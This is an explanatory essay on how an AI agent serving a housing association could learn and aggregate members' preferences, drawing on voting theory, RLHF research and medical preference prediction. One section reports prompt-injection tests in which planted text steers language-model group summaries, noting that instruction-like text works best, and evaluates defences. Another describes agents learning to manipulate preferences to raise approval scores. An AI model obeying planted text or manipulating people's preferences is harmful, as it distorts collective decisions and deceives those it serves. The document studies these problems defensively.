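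The agent can at least test whether the wording matters. Suppose it asks 500 members, picked at random, whether they want a rule that protects sleep after 10 pm, and 62% say yes. It asks the other 500 whether they want a rule that restricts noise in their homes after 10 pm, and 48% say yes. Both questions describe the same rule, and chance alone would rarely produce a 14-point gap. Asking everyone the first question would have given a more precise figure but hidden the effect of the wording. If both versions had won a clear majority, the agent could have been more confident that members wanted the rule.

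People may also have no settled opinion until someone asks. A member might be unable to say whether a playground or a quiet courtyard is better, because they are good in such different ways. A ballot that makes her choose will then record a preference she doesn't have. A £5 discount on one option would decide the matter if she were merely indifferent, but not if she can't compare them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found such gaps in real people.

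People also answer surveys hastily. PRISM participants took a median of 13 minutes to complete a survey of about 20 questions, and wrote an average of 40 words about how AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat these answers as the first things that came to mind, and note that people may leave out whatever they take for granted. For example, few members would think to tell a building manager not to flood the basement. Using digital twins doesn't avoid these errors, because researchers score the twins by how well they reproduce people's survey answers.

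### What a choice between two options leaves out

Training on pairwise comparisons loses some of what people say in their own words. Many PRISM participants attached conditions to their wishes. One wanted no aggressive language from an AI system "unless expressly requested", and another didn't want it to sound human unless someone asked. Participants had been invited to describe different behaviour for different contexts, so the study can't show how often people would mention conditions unprompted.

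A simple preference vector can't represent a preference that depends on a condition. Suppose a member tells the agent not to enter her flat unless she has reported a leak. The agent has one weight for entering and another for whether she has reported a leak. When it compares entering with waiting, the report is the same for both options, so its weight cancels out. If entering has a weight of −5, the agent will stay out even after she reports a leak.

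Adding a feature for entering during a leak fixes this. With a weight of +8 on this feature, entering scores −5 without a leak and +3 with one. The agent can learn this from pairwise comparisons, but only if it records the circumstances of each comparison and asks about leaks as well as ordinary days. It also needs more data because it has more weights to learn. Ten yes-or-no features form 45 pairs, so adding a weight for every pair raises the total from 10 to 55.

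Other participants stated absolute limits, such as never recommending anything illegal. A weighted sum can't represent such a limit, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose a member never wants workers in her flat without notice, and has turned down savings of up to £100 to prevent it. If a pound is worth 0.1 points to her, her answers imply only that an unannounced visit lowers her score by more than 10 points, so a weight of −50 fits them as well as −5,000. With −50, the agent would send someone in unannounced to save her £600. She might accept that, since people who say "never" sometimes change their minds when the stakes are higher. But if she means it, the agent should rule out unannounced visits before it compares any scores.

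People can also use the same word for different things. Among the 49% who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources. Others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. A chatbot can't always satisfy all of them with the same answer. Similarly, if 490 members ask for reliable contractors, 250 of them might mean certified firms and 240 might mean firms their neighbours recommend. A single score for reliability would hide this difference.

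Participants' wishes sometimes conflict. About 15% of participants mentioned whether AI should seem human, and of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. These percentages depend partly on interpretation. When a second person independently classified a tenth of the answers, the two readers' agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

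Answers to open-ended questions rarely show what people would give up. Someone may ask for an AI system that is accurate, brief and kind without saying which matters most. Asking them to choose between a kind answer and a more accurate one would give some evidence of how they weigh kindness against accuracy.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that even perfectly measured preferences are a poor summary of what people value. A preference only ranks one option above another. People form preferences by applying values such as fairness, health or beauty, so an agent that knows their preferences but not the reasons for them may misjudge new options.

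For example, two members both prefer the cleaning firm Alder to its rival Beech. One prefers Alder because it pays its workers better, the other because its van doesn't block the ramp. A third firm, Cedar, pays even more than Alder, but its van blocks the ramp. The first member will want Cedar and the second won't, although their recorded preferences are identical.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person judges the options separately on each value, weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can, and then acts. The second stage may leave some options unranked. A utility function leaves out this possibility because it gives every option a number, which implies that any two can be compared.

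The best reply is that to handle new choices, an agent needs a compact description of what people want. A complete record of a member's reasons would be enormous, and a list of her past comparisons would give little guidance about a boiler she has never seen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They say that utility functions are useful because they are compact, and that every representation trades detail against ease of use. A preference vector can also include some reasons as features. Including wages and access to the ramp would be enough to separate the two members' views of Cedar.

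Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow agreed standards for their roles instead of people's preferences. It would still be hard to find out what people want, because members would have to say which standards they support, and their answers would still depend on how the questions are worded and what they mean by a word like "reliable". A standard for good building managers also wouldn't usually determine which of two sound boilers to buy.

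The disagreement is smaller for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that learned utilities can work there. Most members would probably trade a day of hot water for some amount of money, so a preference vector is a reasonable tool for comparing boiler offers. But they may not accept any amount of money to give up control over who can enter their homes, so the agent should decide questions of entry by following rules the members have agreed on.

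Since each kind of evidence leaves different questions open, an agent would do best to combine several.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as clicks | What people will probably do in similar conditions | Whether they want it, without assumptions about their mistakes |
| Choices between two options | How people trade off the features that varied, in the circumstances recorded | Their reasons, conditions that nobody tested, and whether a refusal is absolute |
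| Answers to a direct question | What people say they want, if different wordings give similar results | What they would say after more thought, or about something they can't compare |
| Descriptions in people's own words | Reasons, conditions, limits and the meaning of words | How many people share a wish they didn't mention, and what they would give up for it |
| Votes on rules | Limits on what the agent may do | Which of the permitted options is best |

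## Strategic answers, planted text and preferences the agent changes

Once an agent acts on evidence about what people want, that evidence can change. Members of the population who know how the agent uses their answers may answer tactically, and someone may submit text written to steer the software that reads it. The agent's decisions can also change what people want, so that later surveys seem to confirm those decisions.

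### Gibbard's theorem

Suppose the association's agent asks members for their favourite way to spend a surplus and picks the option with the most votes. There are 400 members who most want the lift repair, 350 who most want the bicycle store and 250 who most want the garden. If everyone answers honestly, the lift repair wins. But if the 250 who most want the garden prefer the bicycle store to the lift repair, they gain by naming the store, which then wins by 600 to 400. The agent would also conclude that nobody wants a garden.

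A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by answering dishonestly, whatever the others say. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that when people may rank the options in any order, only two kinds of method without chance are strategyproof. One always follows the same person. The other chooses between two fixed options, where lying is pointless because a vote for the option someone likes less can only help it win. In 1978 he extended the result to methods that use chance, showing that a strategyproof one must be a lottery over methods limited to two outcomes and methods in which one person picks from a fixed menu. Following a person drawn at random and holding a majority vote between two options drawn at random are both strategyproof. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed that both results also apply to an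 agent that learns what several people want by watching what they do.

The theorem implies that someone can gain by lying in some situation, but not how often such situations arise. One vote in 1,000 rarely decides anything, and most members wouldn't know how the others had voted. The danger is greater when members coordinate, or when the agent considers how strongly people seem to feel.

### Exaggerated preferences

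In the example of 100 members choosing between a bicycle store and a ramp, the ramp won 56% of the choices at a temperature of 1, because the sixty who slightly preferred the store often picked the ramp by mistake. But the sixty can get the store built by picking it every time, as if they cared a great deal. The ramp's share then falls to 28%, or to 40% if the forty who prefer the ramp respond by always picking it. In both cases the agent builds the store, and average utility is 0.40 instead of 0.66.

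*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that this incentive is general. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula and the training questions are like the ones the agent will face, anyone can gain by exaggerating, and they always gain more by exaggerating more. If everyone already picks their preferred option every time, no one can exaggerate further and pooled training becomes strategyproof. So the agent relies on people's errors to learn how much they care, but those errors also leave room to exaggerate. The agent can't count on honesty to prevent this, since a member who thinks for a moment and picks the store every time hasn't lied in any ordinary sense.

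In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined a published method meant to maximise average utility across people. They found that one person's false claim can reduce that average from almost the highest possible level to almost nothing. In their worst case, someone who disagrees with everyone else claims a very strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about. For example, a member who wants a noisy contractor might claim to care enormously about blue vans, knowing that only this contractor has one.

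### The price of ruling out lies

Strategyproof methods can also choose badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Gibbard's result to prove that, with k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. For the association, this limit would be a thousandth. The worst cases occur when the method follows one person's preferences and everyone else wants the opposite, or when it considers only two options and both are worthless.

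The loss is much smaller on real data. *Algorithmic Impact* fitted a preference vector to each person in four datasets and compared following a randomly chosen person's vector with following the average vector. It measured utility as the gain over choosing between two options by coin toss.

| Choices between | Average lead of the majority | Gain lost by following a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 points | 15.7% |
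| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine outcomes | 41 points | 41.8% |

The more people agree, the less it matters whom the agent follows. These figures probably overstate the loss from following a random member instead of the average vector, because the average vector does this well only if people report their preferences honestly, and they have reason not to. But the loss has no upper limit when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the ramp example, following a random member gives an average utility of 0.50, slightly worse than the 0.53 from tossing a coin.

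A less drastic method is to hold a separate vote on each two-way choice. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that this is strategyproof if a person's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the separate choices. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out this method, because that assumption excludes many of the preferences the theorem allows. The votes still don't measure how much people care, so the ramp would lose 60 to 40.

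Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the members' values for each weight. If five members' weights on quiet are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last member claims 100 instead, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. Their method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result among the weights that fit the data. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks with the square root of the number of answers per person.

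The proof requires that the agent can set each feature independently. The best policy then sets each feature to one end of its range, and the median amounts to a majority vote on which end. Boiler offers don't meet this condition, because cheaper ones tend to mean more days without hot water. The guarantee of good choices also requires the number of answers per person to grow with the square of the number of people, so the method suits a small panel better than an association of 1,000.

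### Learning from actions that have consequences

An agent can also discourage lying by making people give something up to do it. Fickinger and colleagues start from assistance games, models in which an agent helps a person whose preferences it has to learn from their actions. With one person, both want the same result, so the person gains nothing by misleading the agent. With several people, the agent maximises their total utility but each person cares about their own, so someone may gain by misleading it. In the version they study, people first act for their own benefit while the agent watches. The agent then infers what they want and acts for everyone.

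Suppose the agent sets the common room to the average temperature of two members' flats. One member likes 18 degrees and sets his flat to 18. The other likes 22, and her discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 22. If she honestly set her flat to 22, the common room would be at 20. Her best setting depends on how much she cares about her own flat.

| Importance of her flat compared with the common room | Her best setting | Common room |
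|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 22.0 |
| Equal | 22.8 | 20.4 |
| Ten times as great | 22.1 | 20.0 |

If both care equally about the two rooms and both exaggerate, their flats end up at 17 and 23. The common room is back at 20, so neither gains anything from making their own flat uncomfortable.

In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that people always do best by acting honestly if the results of their own actions matter enough to them. Suppose a member scores options in whole points from 0 to 10. She loses at least 1 point if she chooses anything but a favourite, and the agent's decision can gain her at most 10. If her own result counts more than ten times as much as the result of the agent's decision, she can't gain by misleading the agent, whatever method it uses. If her two best options might differ by only 0.1 points, her own result has to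 count more than 100 times as much.

People also have less reason to vote tactically when the agent's decision matters less relative to what they get from their own actions. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. An honest vote makes a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice gets her 0.40. But if she also receives whatever she votes for, an honest vote gets her 0.83 and a tactical one 0.80. Fickinger and colleagues found that, across all possible utilities for three options that add up to one, giving people what they vote for reduces the share with a reason to vote tactically from a third to a ninth. In their simulated grid world, where one person's behaviour could sway the agent more directly, that person became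 honest only when her own actions counted about 100 times as much as the agent's.

They apply the idea to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters had trained it to mix racist comments into its conversation. Anonymous users faced no consequences for this, and Fickinger and colleagues argue that it would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

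The association's agent could learn about heating from members' own thermostats, but it couldn't learn which boiler they prefer in the same way, because members don't each buy one for the building. The protection is also uneven, since someone who is rarely at home can turn up her heating without suffering for it. And people's own choices reveal only their favourites. If one member values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total but neither would choose it. The researchers propose letting people choose repeatedly and benefit from each option only the first time, so that they work down their lists. The distortion of this method grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of options.

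Members can also influence the result by staying silent. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people who decide how much to tell their AI representatives. Telling them more takes effort, and each representative fills the gaps with what a typical person wants. The joint decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Suppose a typical person wants 20 degrees. If the two want 17 and 23, each has to tell their representative more to offset the other. If they want 23 and 24, one can say little and rely on the other to raise the average. An agent that treats a quiet member as typical may therefore be wrong about her, although the evidence is a two-person mathematical model, not an experiment.

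### Planted text in group statements

When a language model summarises what people have written, someone can submit text that the model follows as an instruction instead of treating it as an opinion. This is called prompt injection. In a group of five, planted text may decide the whole summary, whereas an honest opinion is only one of the five being summarised.

Gudiño-Rosero tested this in the thesis that also contains the Brazilian experiment. The data came from a 2023 study in Britain, in which groups of about five people wrote opinions on policies such as the minimum wage. Seven language models drafted a joint statement for each group, first from the real opinions and then with one opinion replaced by planted text. Another model classified each statement as for the policy, against it or undecided. The comparison covered only cases where the statement drafted from the real opinions matched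 the majority view.

The planted text worked best when opinion was evenly divided. Text in favour of a policy turned 79% of undecided statements and 58% of opposing ones into support. Text against a policy turned 49% of undecided statements and 35% of supportive ones into opposition. Text that read like a procedural instruction was more effective than emotional appeals, false authority or invented statistics. With nearly all the models, text that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties shifted more statements than text that favoured left-wing pro-independence parties. Some of the shifts may instead have happened because the planted text replaced a real opinion, since losing one opinion in a group split three to two can remove the majority.

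Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one small model, one after another.

| Defence | Statements that planted text shifted |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Software that detects and deletes planted text | 47.7% |
| The same, with each opinion reduced to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The same, with the model trained to count positions before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the planted texts and flagged no real opinions, but on its own it prevented fewer than a fifth of the shifts. Training the model to count helped most, so the model was apparently poor at working out the majority from the opinions that remained. Replacing that training with a calculator left 29.6% of statements shifted.

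The full defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no planted text. If all these changes are mistakes, the defence causes more wrong shifts than it prevents unless at least 28% of discussions contain planted text. If 30 of 300 discussions contained it, the defence would prevent about 11 shifts and cause about 40. Some of the changes may be corrections, because the undefended model didn't always identify the majority either.

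It would be simpler for the association to have members tick "for", "against" or "undecided" and count the ticks with ordinary software. The language model would only summarise their reasons, so planted text could distort the summary but not the count. A detector would still help protect the summary, but Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study any published detector and learn to evade it. The test covered only texts that people could read, one in each group.

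### When the agent changes what people want

Even an honest answer can mislead the agent if its earlier decisions shaped that answer. Suppose members can report repairs to a caretaker or through an app. Of the 1,000 members, 550 prefer the caretaker and 450 the app. The agent wrongly estimates that 520 prefer the app, and ends the caretaker's office hours. Over the next year, 220 of the 550 get used to the app and come to prefer it. The agent asks everyone again, finds that 670 prefer the app, and concludes that it was right.

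A random sample wouldn't reveal the mistake, because 67% is now the correct figure. If the agent had dropped the app instead, perhaps 90 of the 450 would have come to prefer the caretaker. The second survey would then have shown 64% in his favour, so it would have seemed to support whichever decision the agent made.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal model of such cases. In it, a person's preferences can change, and the agent can affect how they change. The same event can be good by one set of preferences and bad by another, whereas in the usual model of an agent's decisions, one fixed set determines how good each result is.

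The paper shows that existing training methods may systematically reward questionable influence. For instance, if the association trained its agent to maximise approval in next year's survey, the agent might learn to send members messages promoting the app. It could learn this without any plan to manipulate them, since training favours whatever raises the score. In Milli and colleagues' study, the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected left users feeling worse about their political opponents, which suggests how easily a system can have such effects.

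### Which preferences should count

To judge the agent, the association has to decide which preferences to use. Suppose promotion would win over 440 of the 550 members who first preferred the caretaker. Without the agent, both services would have stayed open and 80 of the 550 would have moved to the app anyway. The table gives the share of members who get the service they prefer under each of three standards.

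| Policy | Initial preferences | Final preferences | Preferences without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker only | 55% | 64% | 47% |
| App only | 45% | 67% | 53% |
| App only, with promotion | 45% | 89% | 53% |

Judging by initial preferences favours the caretaker. The agent gains nothing by changing anyone's mind, but it must also ignore what members learn. Someone who dreaded the app may find that it gets leaks fixed sooner. After ten years, the agent would still be acting on opinions that few members hold.

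The app with promotion does best when judged by members' final preferences. This standard gives weight to the views of members who are glad they changed their minds, but it rewards the policy that changes the most minds, regardless of how. An agent could score even higher by making the caretaker slow and unhelpful before closing his office.

Members would have favoured the app without the agent, and an agent that goes by those preferences has no reason to promote it. This standard allows for changes that would have happened anyway, but nobody can observe those preferences directly. The agent could estimate them by leaving both services open to 100 randomly chosen members. The estimate would have a typical error of about 5 percentage points, small enough to suggest that much of the rise to 67% came from the agent's decision. However, members talk to their neighbours, so the decision could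 still affect their answers, and the agent can't leave anyone out of a decision about a shared boiler. The preferences members would have had without the agent also aren't necessarily better, since they might have believed a false rumour about the app.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight possible standards and finds that each may fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. A ban on changing anyone's preferences, for example, would rule out all three policies in the table, because even keeping only the caretaker wins some people over. The association could reduce the problem by testing changes before making them permanent. If the caretaker's office stayed open during the app's first year, members could compare the two, and the agent would learn more from the second survey than how well people had adapted to the only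 service left.

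## Predicted agreement and actual consent

Even if the agent could correctly predict every member's answer to every question, it would still need to justify acting on its predictions instead of asking. Medical ethicists have debated this issue in the most detail, because doctors often have to treat people who can't say what they want.

### The patient preference predictor

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't make their own decisions when important ones are due. A surrogate, usually a close relative, then decides for them and is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this is the right choice.

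A patient preference predictor is software that tries to answer the factual question. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014. They wanted to survey many people about imaginary medical situations, record details such as their age, gender and religion, and use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. Doctors could use the estimate in three ways:

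- as information for their discussion with the surrogate
- as a weak default, which applies unless the surrogate objects
- as a strong default, which applies unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no instructions, and whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Survey-based predictions might indicate that most young women in her position would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would want it.

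### How often relatives are right

Supporters of these tools start from the mistakes surrogates make about what patients want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) drew on 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates guessed their answers. Across 19,526 answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than relatives appointed by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. The evidence on discussion is mixed, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review that found median agreement of 71%, includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates who had heard the patient discuss such matters did better.

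Many people overestimate how well they know their partner's wishes. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over whose partners had also taken part in the survey. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but only 35% to 81% gave the partner's actual answer, depending on the question. On three questions about medical treatment they averaged 1.9 correct answers, or 63%. Giving the survey's most common answer every time would have been right about 72% of the time. (People could also answer "don't know", which may explain part of the gap.)

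As with digital twins, a high accuracy score may reflect little knowledge of the person. In one scenario in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 195 of 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Their surrogates guessed correctly in 96% of cases, but guessing yes for everyone would have been correct in 97.5%. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused.

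Simple software can predict whether patients want treatment about as accurately as their relatives or other surrogates can. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule drawn from American opinion surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

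Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first predictor trained by machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that its accuracy was up to 70.6%, which equals or exceeds typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy. Their own version, which uses a language model, does not yet have a finished and formally tested prototype.

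All these figures come from imaginary scenarios. Nobody can check a prediction about a patient who never recovers, and the illness may have changed the views of a patient who does.

### The case for acting on a prediction

Doctors can't avoid a decision by refusing to predict what a patient would want. While the young woman's family disagrees, tube feeding continues, and she hasn't consented to that either. Similarly, if the association's agent did nothing without a ballot, the heating would stay on last year's timetable, which might suit fewer members than the one it would have chosen by predicting their preferences.

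Funer and Hempeler would rather use software to help people write advance directives, documents that set out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Earp and colleagues reply that too few people write one, despite decades of campaigns. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes patients more likely to get the care they wanted. A hospital could combine the two approaches by using predictions only for patients who left no usable instructions.

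Asking everyone also favours people who have time to answer. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) reports that only 8% of Madrid's citizens voted when the city held an online vote on renovating a major square. Suppose the association's agent asks all 1,000 members whether to move noisy repairs to the evening. The 300 retired members include 240 who are in favour, and the 700 who go out to work include 210, so 45% of the membership supports the change. If half the retired members vote and only a tenth of the others do, the change passes with 64%. An agent that predicted every member's vote and got a random fifth of them wrong would estimate support at about 47% and correctly keep the current repair times. Following up a random sample of members would also work, but not for every choice.

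### Consent as an act

Suppose the agent knows for certain that a member would let a plumber into her flat on Tuesday if it asked her. If it sends the plumber without asking, she may be happy with the repair and still object that she never gave permission. The agent knew how she would use her right to decide, but acted before she could use it. It might also have correctly predicted the conditions she would set, such as keeping the cat indoors, but she had no chance to set them herself.

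Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who make this point about advance directives. A directive is "performative, not merely evidentiary", which means that it does more than give evidence of what the patient wants. By writing it, the patient makes a decision, much as someone does by signing a contract. Medical ethics accordingly ranks the grounds for treating a patient:

1. the patient's own decision, if they can make one
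2. wishes they expressed earlier, ideally in a directive
3. wishes that others infer from their values and past choices
4. their best interests

A predictor belongs on the third level, and Earp and colleagues accept this ranking. The medical case therefore supports an agent's use of predictions less than it first seems to. Doctors turn to predictions when a patient can't decide, while the association's members can decide but don't have time to decide everything.

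People usually deal with a lack of time by delegating. Members who hire a building manager authorise him to replace light bulbs without a vote, and he then judges which kind they would like. An agent with the same authority can use predictions to make that judgement. The predictions help it use its authority well, but the authority comes from the members' decision to delegate. Entering a flat normally requires the resident's permission, and neither a prediction nor a majority vote of the other members can replace it.

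### Group statistics as a reason for treating one person

Shalowitz and colleagues imagine finding that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had advanced Alzheimer's disease. They say this would be strong evidence about what one such patient would want. Some critics reply that decisions on his behalf should rest only on reasons he would have considered himself, which may not include his ancestry or education. Using the statistic also means that all the mistakes affect the 10% who differ from the rest of their group.

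The personalised predictor partly addresses this objection, because it uses the patient's own words and choices. Earp and colleagues also warn against holding software to a higher standard than relatives. If a son knew from a recent conversation that his father would refuse a treatment, doctors would probably accept the son's word even if he didn't know his father's reasons.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that personalising the model doesn't solve the problem. If the patient's writing contains a relevant statement, relatives and doctors would do better to read it. If it doesn't, the model relies on patterns in other people's text while sounding like the patient. She proposes software that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with the date, source and context.

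The association's agent could adopt this idea, since a member can easily dispute a quotation from her own email. But Marchegiani's two cases leave out evidence that is spread across many small choices. Hundreds of these may together show that a member avoids noise, even if she never wrote about it. A model can combine them to find a pattern that nobody would notice by reading them one at a time. The agent could then show her how far its prediction for her differs from its prediction for an average member, so she can see how much depends on her own record.

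The objection matters less for shared decisions. To choose a boiler, the agent needs to know how many members want each offer, and statistics are the right evidence for that. But the objection does matter if the agent sends a plumber into one tenant's flat because 90% of tenants her age wouldn't mind.

### Changing one's mind

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A predictor that relied on old data would miss many of these changes. Even if a predictor foresaw every change, people would still want their new answer to determine their care because they gave it.

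In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues say their predictor should aim at the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen otherwise. For example, doctors shouldn't withhold a drip from an unconscious patient just because a morbid fear of needles would have made her refuse it. This aim is reasonable for an unconscious patient, but dangerous for someone who can speak. An agent with the same aim could dismiss a member's refusal to let the plumber in as a passing mood, and overrule her because it predicts she would really prefer a working tap.

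People may also care how others find out what they want. A patient might accept a prediction based on a questionnaire but not one based on her social-media posts. Earp and colleagues would therefore make the predictor voluntary, and let people choose in advance which data it uses and how much weight its predictions get compared with their relatives' views.

Patients and relatives may disagree about who should control a preference predictor. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed supported the idea of a predictor. But a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should decide how treatment decisions are made, whatever the patient would have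 preferred. The surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care. Members could have a similar worry about an agent whose managers want to save money.

### Decisions by a group

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) ask whether language models that stand in for voters serve the purposes of democracy. They grant that such models, if they worked well, might follow voters' wishes more faithfully than politicians do. Their objections concern the other things voting achieves.

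People who lose a vote need a reason to accept the result. A member who loses on a show of hands has seen that the other side had more votes. If the agent reports that 520 predicted votes beat 480, she can't check whether those 520 members hold the views it attributes to them. Publishing each member's predicted vote would help her check, but would expose people's private opinions to their neighbours.

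Lazar and Manuali also value participation itself, because people develop civic virtue by exercising it. Someone whose software votes for her gets no practice in weighing her own interests against her neighbours'. She misses the chance to change her mind after hearing from people who disagree.

Discussion can bring out facts that a prediction leaves out. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that 700 members would vote to seal the cellar vents to save on heating. At a meeting, a retired builder explains that the cellar became very damp the last time someone sealed them, and most of the 700 change their minds. The agent could have predicted their new view only if it had known about the damp. An ordinary postal ballot would have failed in the same way, so this is an objection to deciding without discussion, whether by ballot or by prediction.

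Supporters of augmented democracy, in which software helps citizens take part more often and on more detailed questions, reply that people already delegate most political decisions. Gudiño-Rosero points out that voters must choose between parties' bundles of policies, whereas a personal digital twin could represent them on each policy separately. In the Brazilian experiment, language models predicted people's choices better than the assumption that everyone supports every proposal of the candidate on their side of politics. This suggests that a twin could follow a voter's wishes more closely than her party's programme does.

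Grandi argues that delegation could even encourage people to think. He imagines a citizen called Sylvia whose "voting avatar" shows her how it will vote, with its reasons and links to articles. When it proposes voting against extra visas for refugees, she spends five minutes correcting it and understands her own view better as a result. But the example is fictional, and in it Sylvia ignores the avatar's message on most days.

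The augmented-democracy reply works best where the alternative is a vote for a party every few years, and is weaker for an association that can hold meetings. Lazar and Manuali add that democratic values matter much more when the stakes are high, so an agent that acts on predictions takes little away from members' civic life when it picks light bulbs, but a good deal when it decides whether to sell the garden.

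### What safeguards can repair

Suppose members vote on which matters the agent may decide by predicting their votes. The agent notifies them of each decision, and they can correct their predicted vote, opt out of prediction, or appeal to a panel of other members. The agent reverses decisions where it can, and members can override it on anything that concerns only their own home.

| Objection | With perfect predictions | With these safeguards |
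|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses wrong | Disappears | Corrections and appeals limit the harm |
| It uses group statistics to decide about one person | The result is right, but perhaps for the wrong reasons | Members can opt out |
| Nobody consented | Remains | Answered for the matters on the list, but not for entry to a flat |
| Members can't change their minds or contest a result | Remains | Mostly answered if the agent can reverse the decision |
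| Losers can't check the result | Remains, since they can't see that the predictions are perfect | Partly answered if the panel checks predictions against a random sample |
| Members stop taking part and arguing | Remains | Remains unless the association also holds meetings and real votes |

Silence isn't consent, even when people have been notified and can opt out. Suppose 200 members object to a new quiet-hours rule, and the agent tells everyone it will assume they agree unless they reply. If the objectors reply at the film site's rate of 1.2%, the agent will hear from only two or three of them.

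Letting members correct their predicted votes can make the result worse if some groups do so more than others. Suppose the agent predicts 520 votes for a new entry system and 480 against. It is wrong about 60 members in each direction, so its totals are correct. The 60 it wrongly counts in favour are retired, and half of them correct their votes. The 60 it wrongly counts against work nights, and only six of them correct theirs. Support falls to 496, and the agent drops a system that most members want. The agent should therefore check a random sample of its predictions as well as accepting corrections.

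People could also approve predictions before the agent acts on them. Earp and colleagues (2026) describe a suggestion that a predictor fill in an advance directive, which the person would then edit and approve while still able to. The approved document would record the person's own decision. The association's agent could likewise send members completed ballots to edit and approve, although some members would approve whatever it had filled in. It could measure this effect by sending blank ballots to a random half of the members and comparing the votes, much as it would test the wording of a question.

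A right to override the prediction is weaker if people have to justify using it. Under Rid and Wendler's strong default, the surrogate needs a compelling reason to depart from the prediction. Critics of the personalised version fear that even an optional prediction would make relatives feel they have to prove it wrong. Members should be able to refuse a decision about their own home without giving a reason.

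The agent can undo a change to the heating timetable, but not an unwanted visit to someone's flat or the purchase of a boiler that the association has already paid for. Members need to have their say before decisions that cannot be undone.

The association's closest equivalent to an unconscious patient is a member who is on a long flight when a pipe bursts in her flat. Nobody can ask her, and waiting would do harm. The agent can reasonably send a plumber on the assumption that she would want one, then tell her what it did as soon as she can be reached. If she had said beforehand that nobody may enter, her stated wish would outrank the prediction. The agent might still have good reason to send someone in if the water is ruining the flat below, but it would then be acting to protect her neighbour, without her consent.
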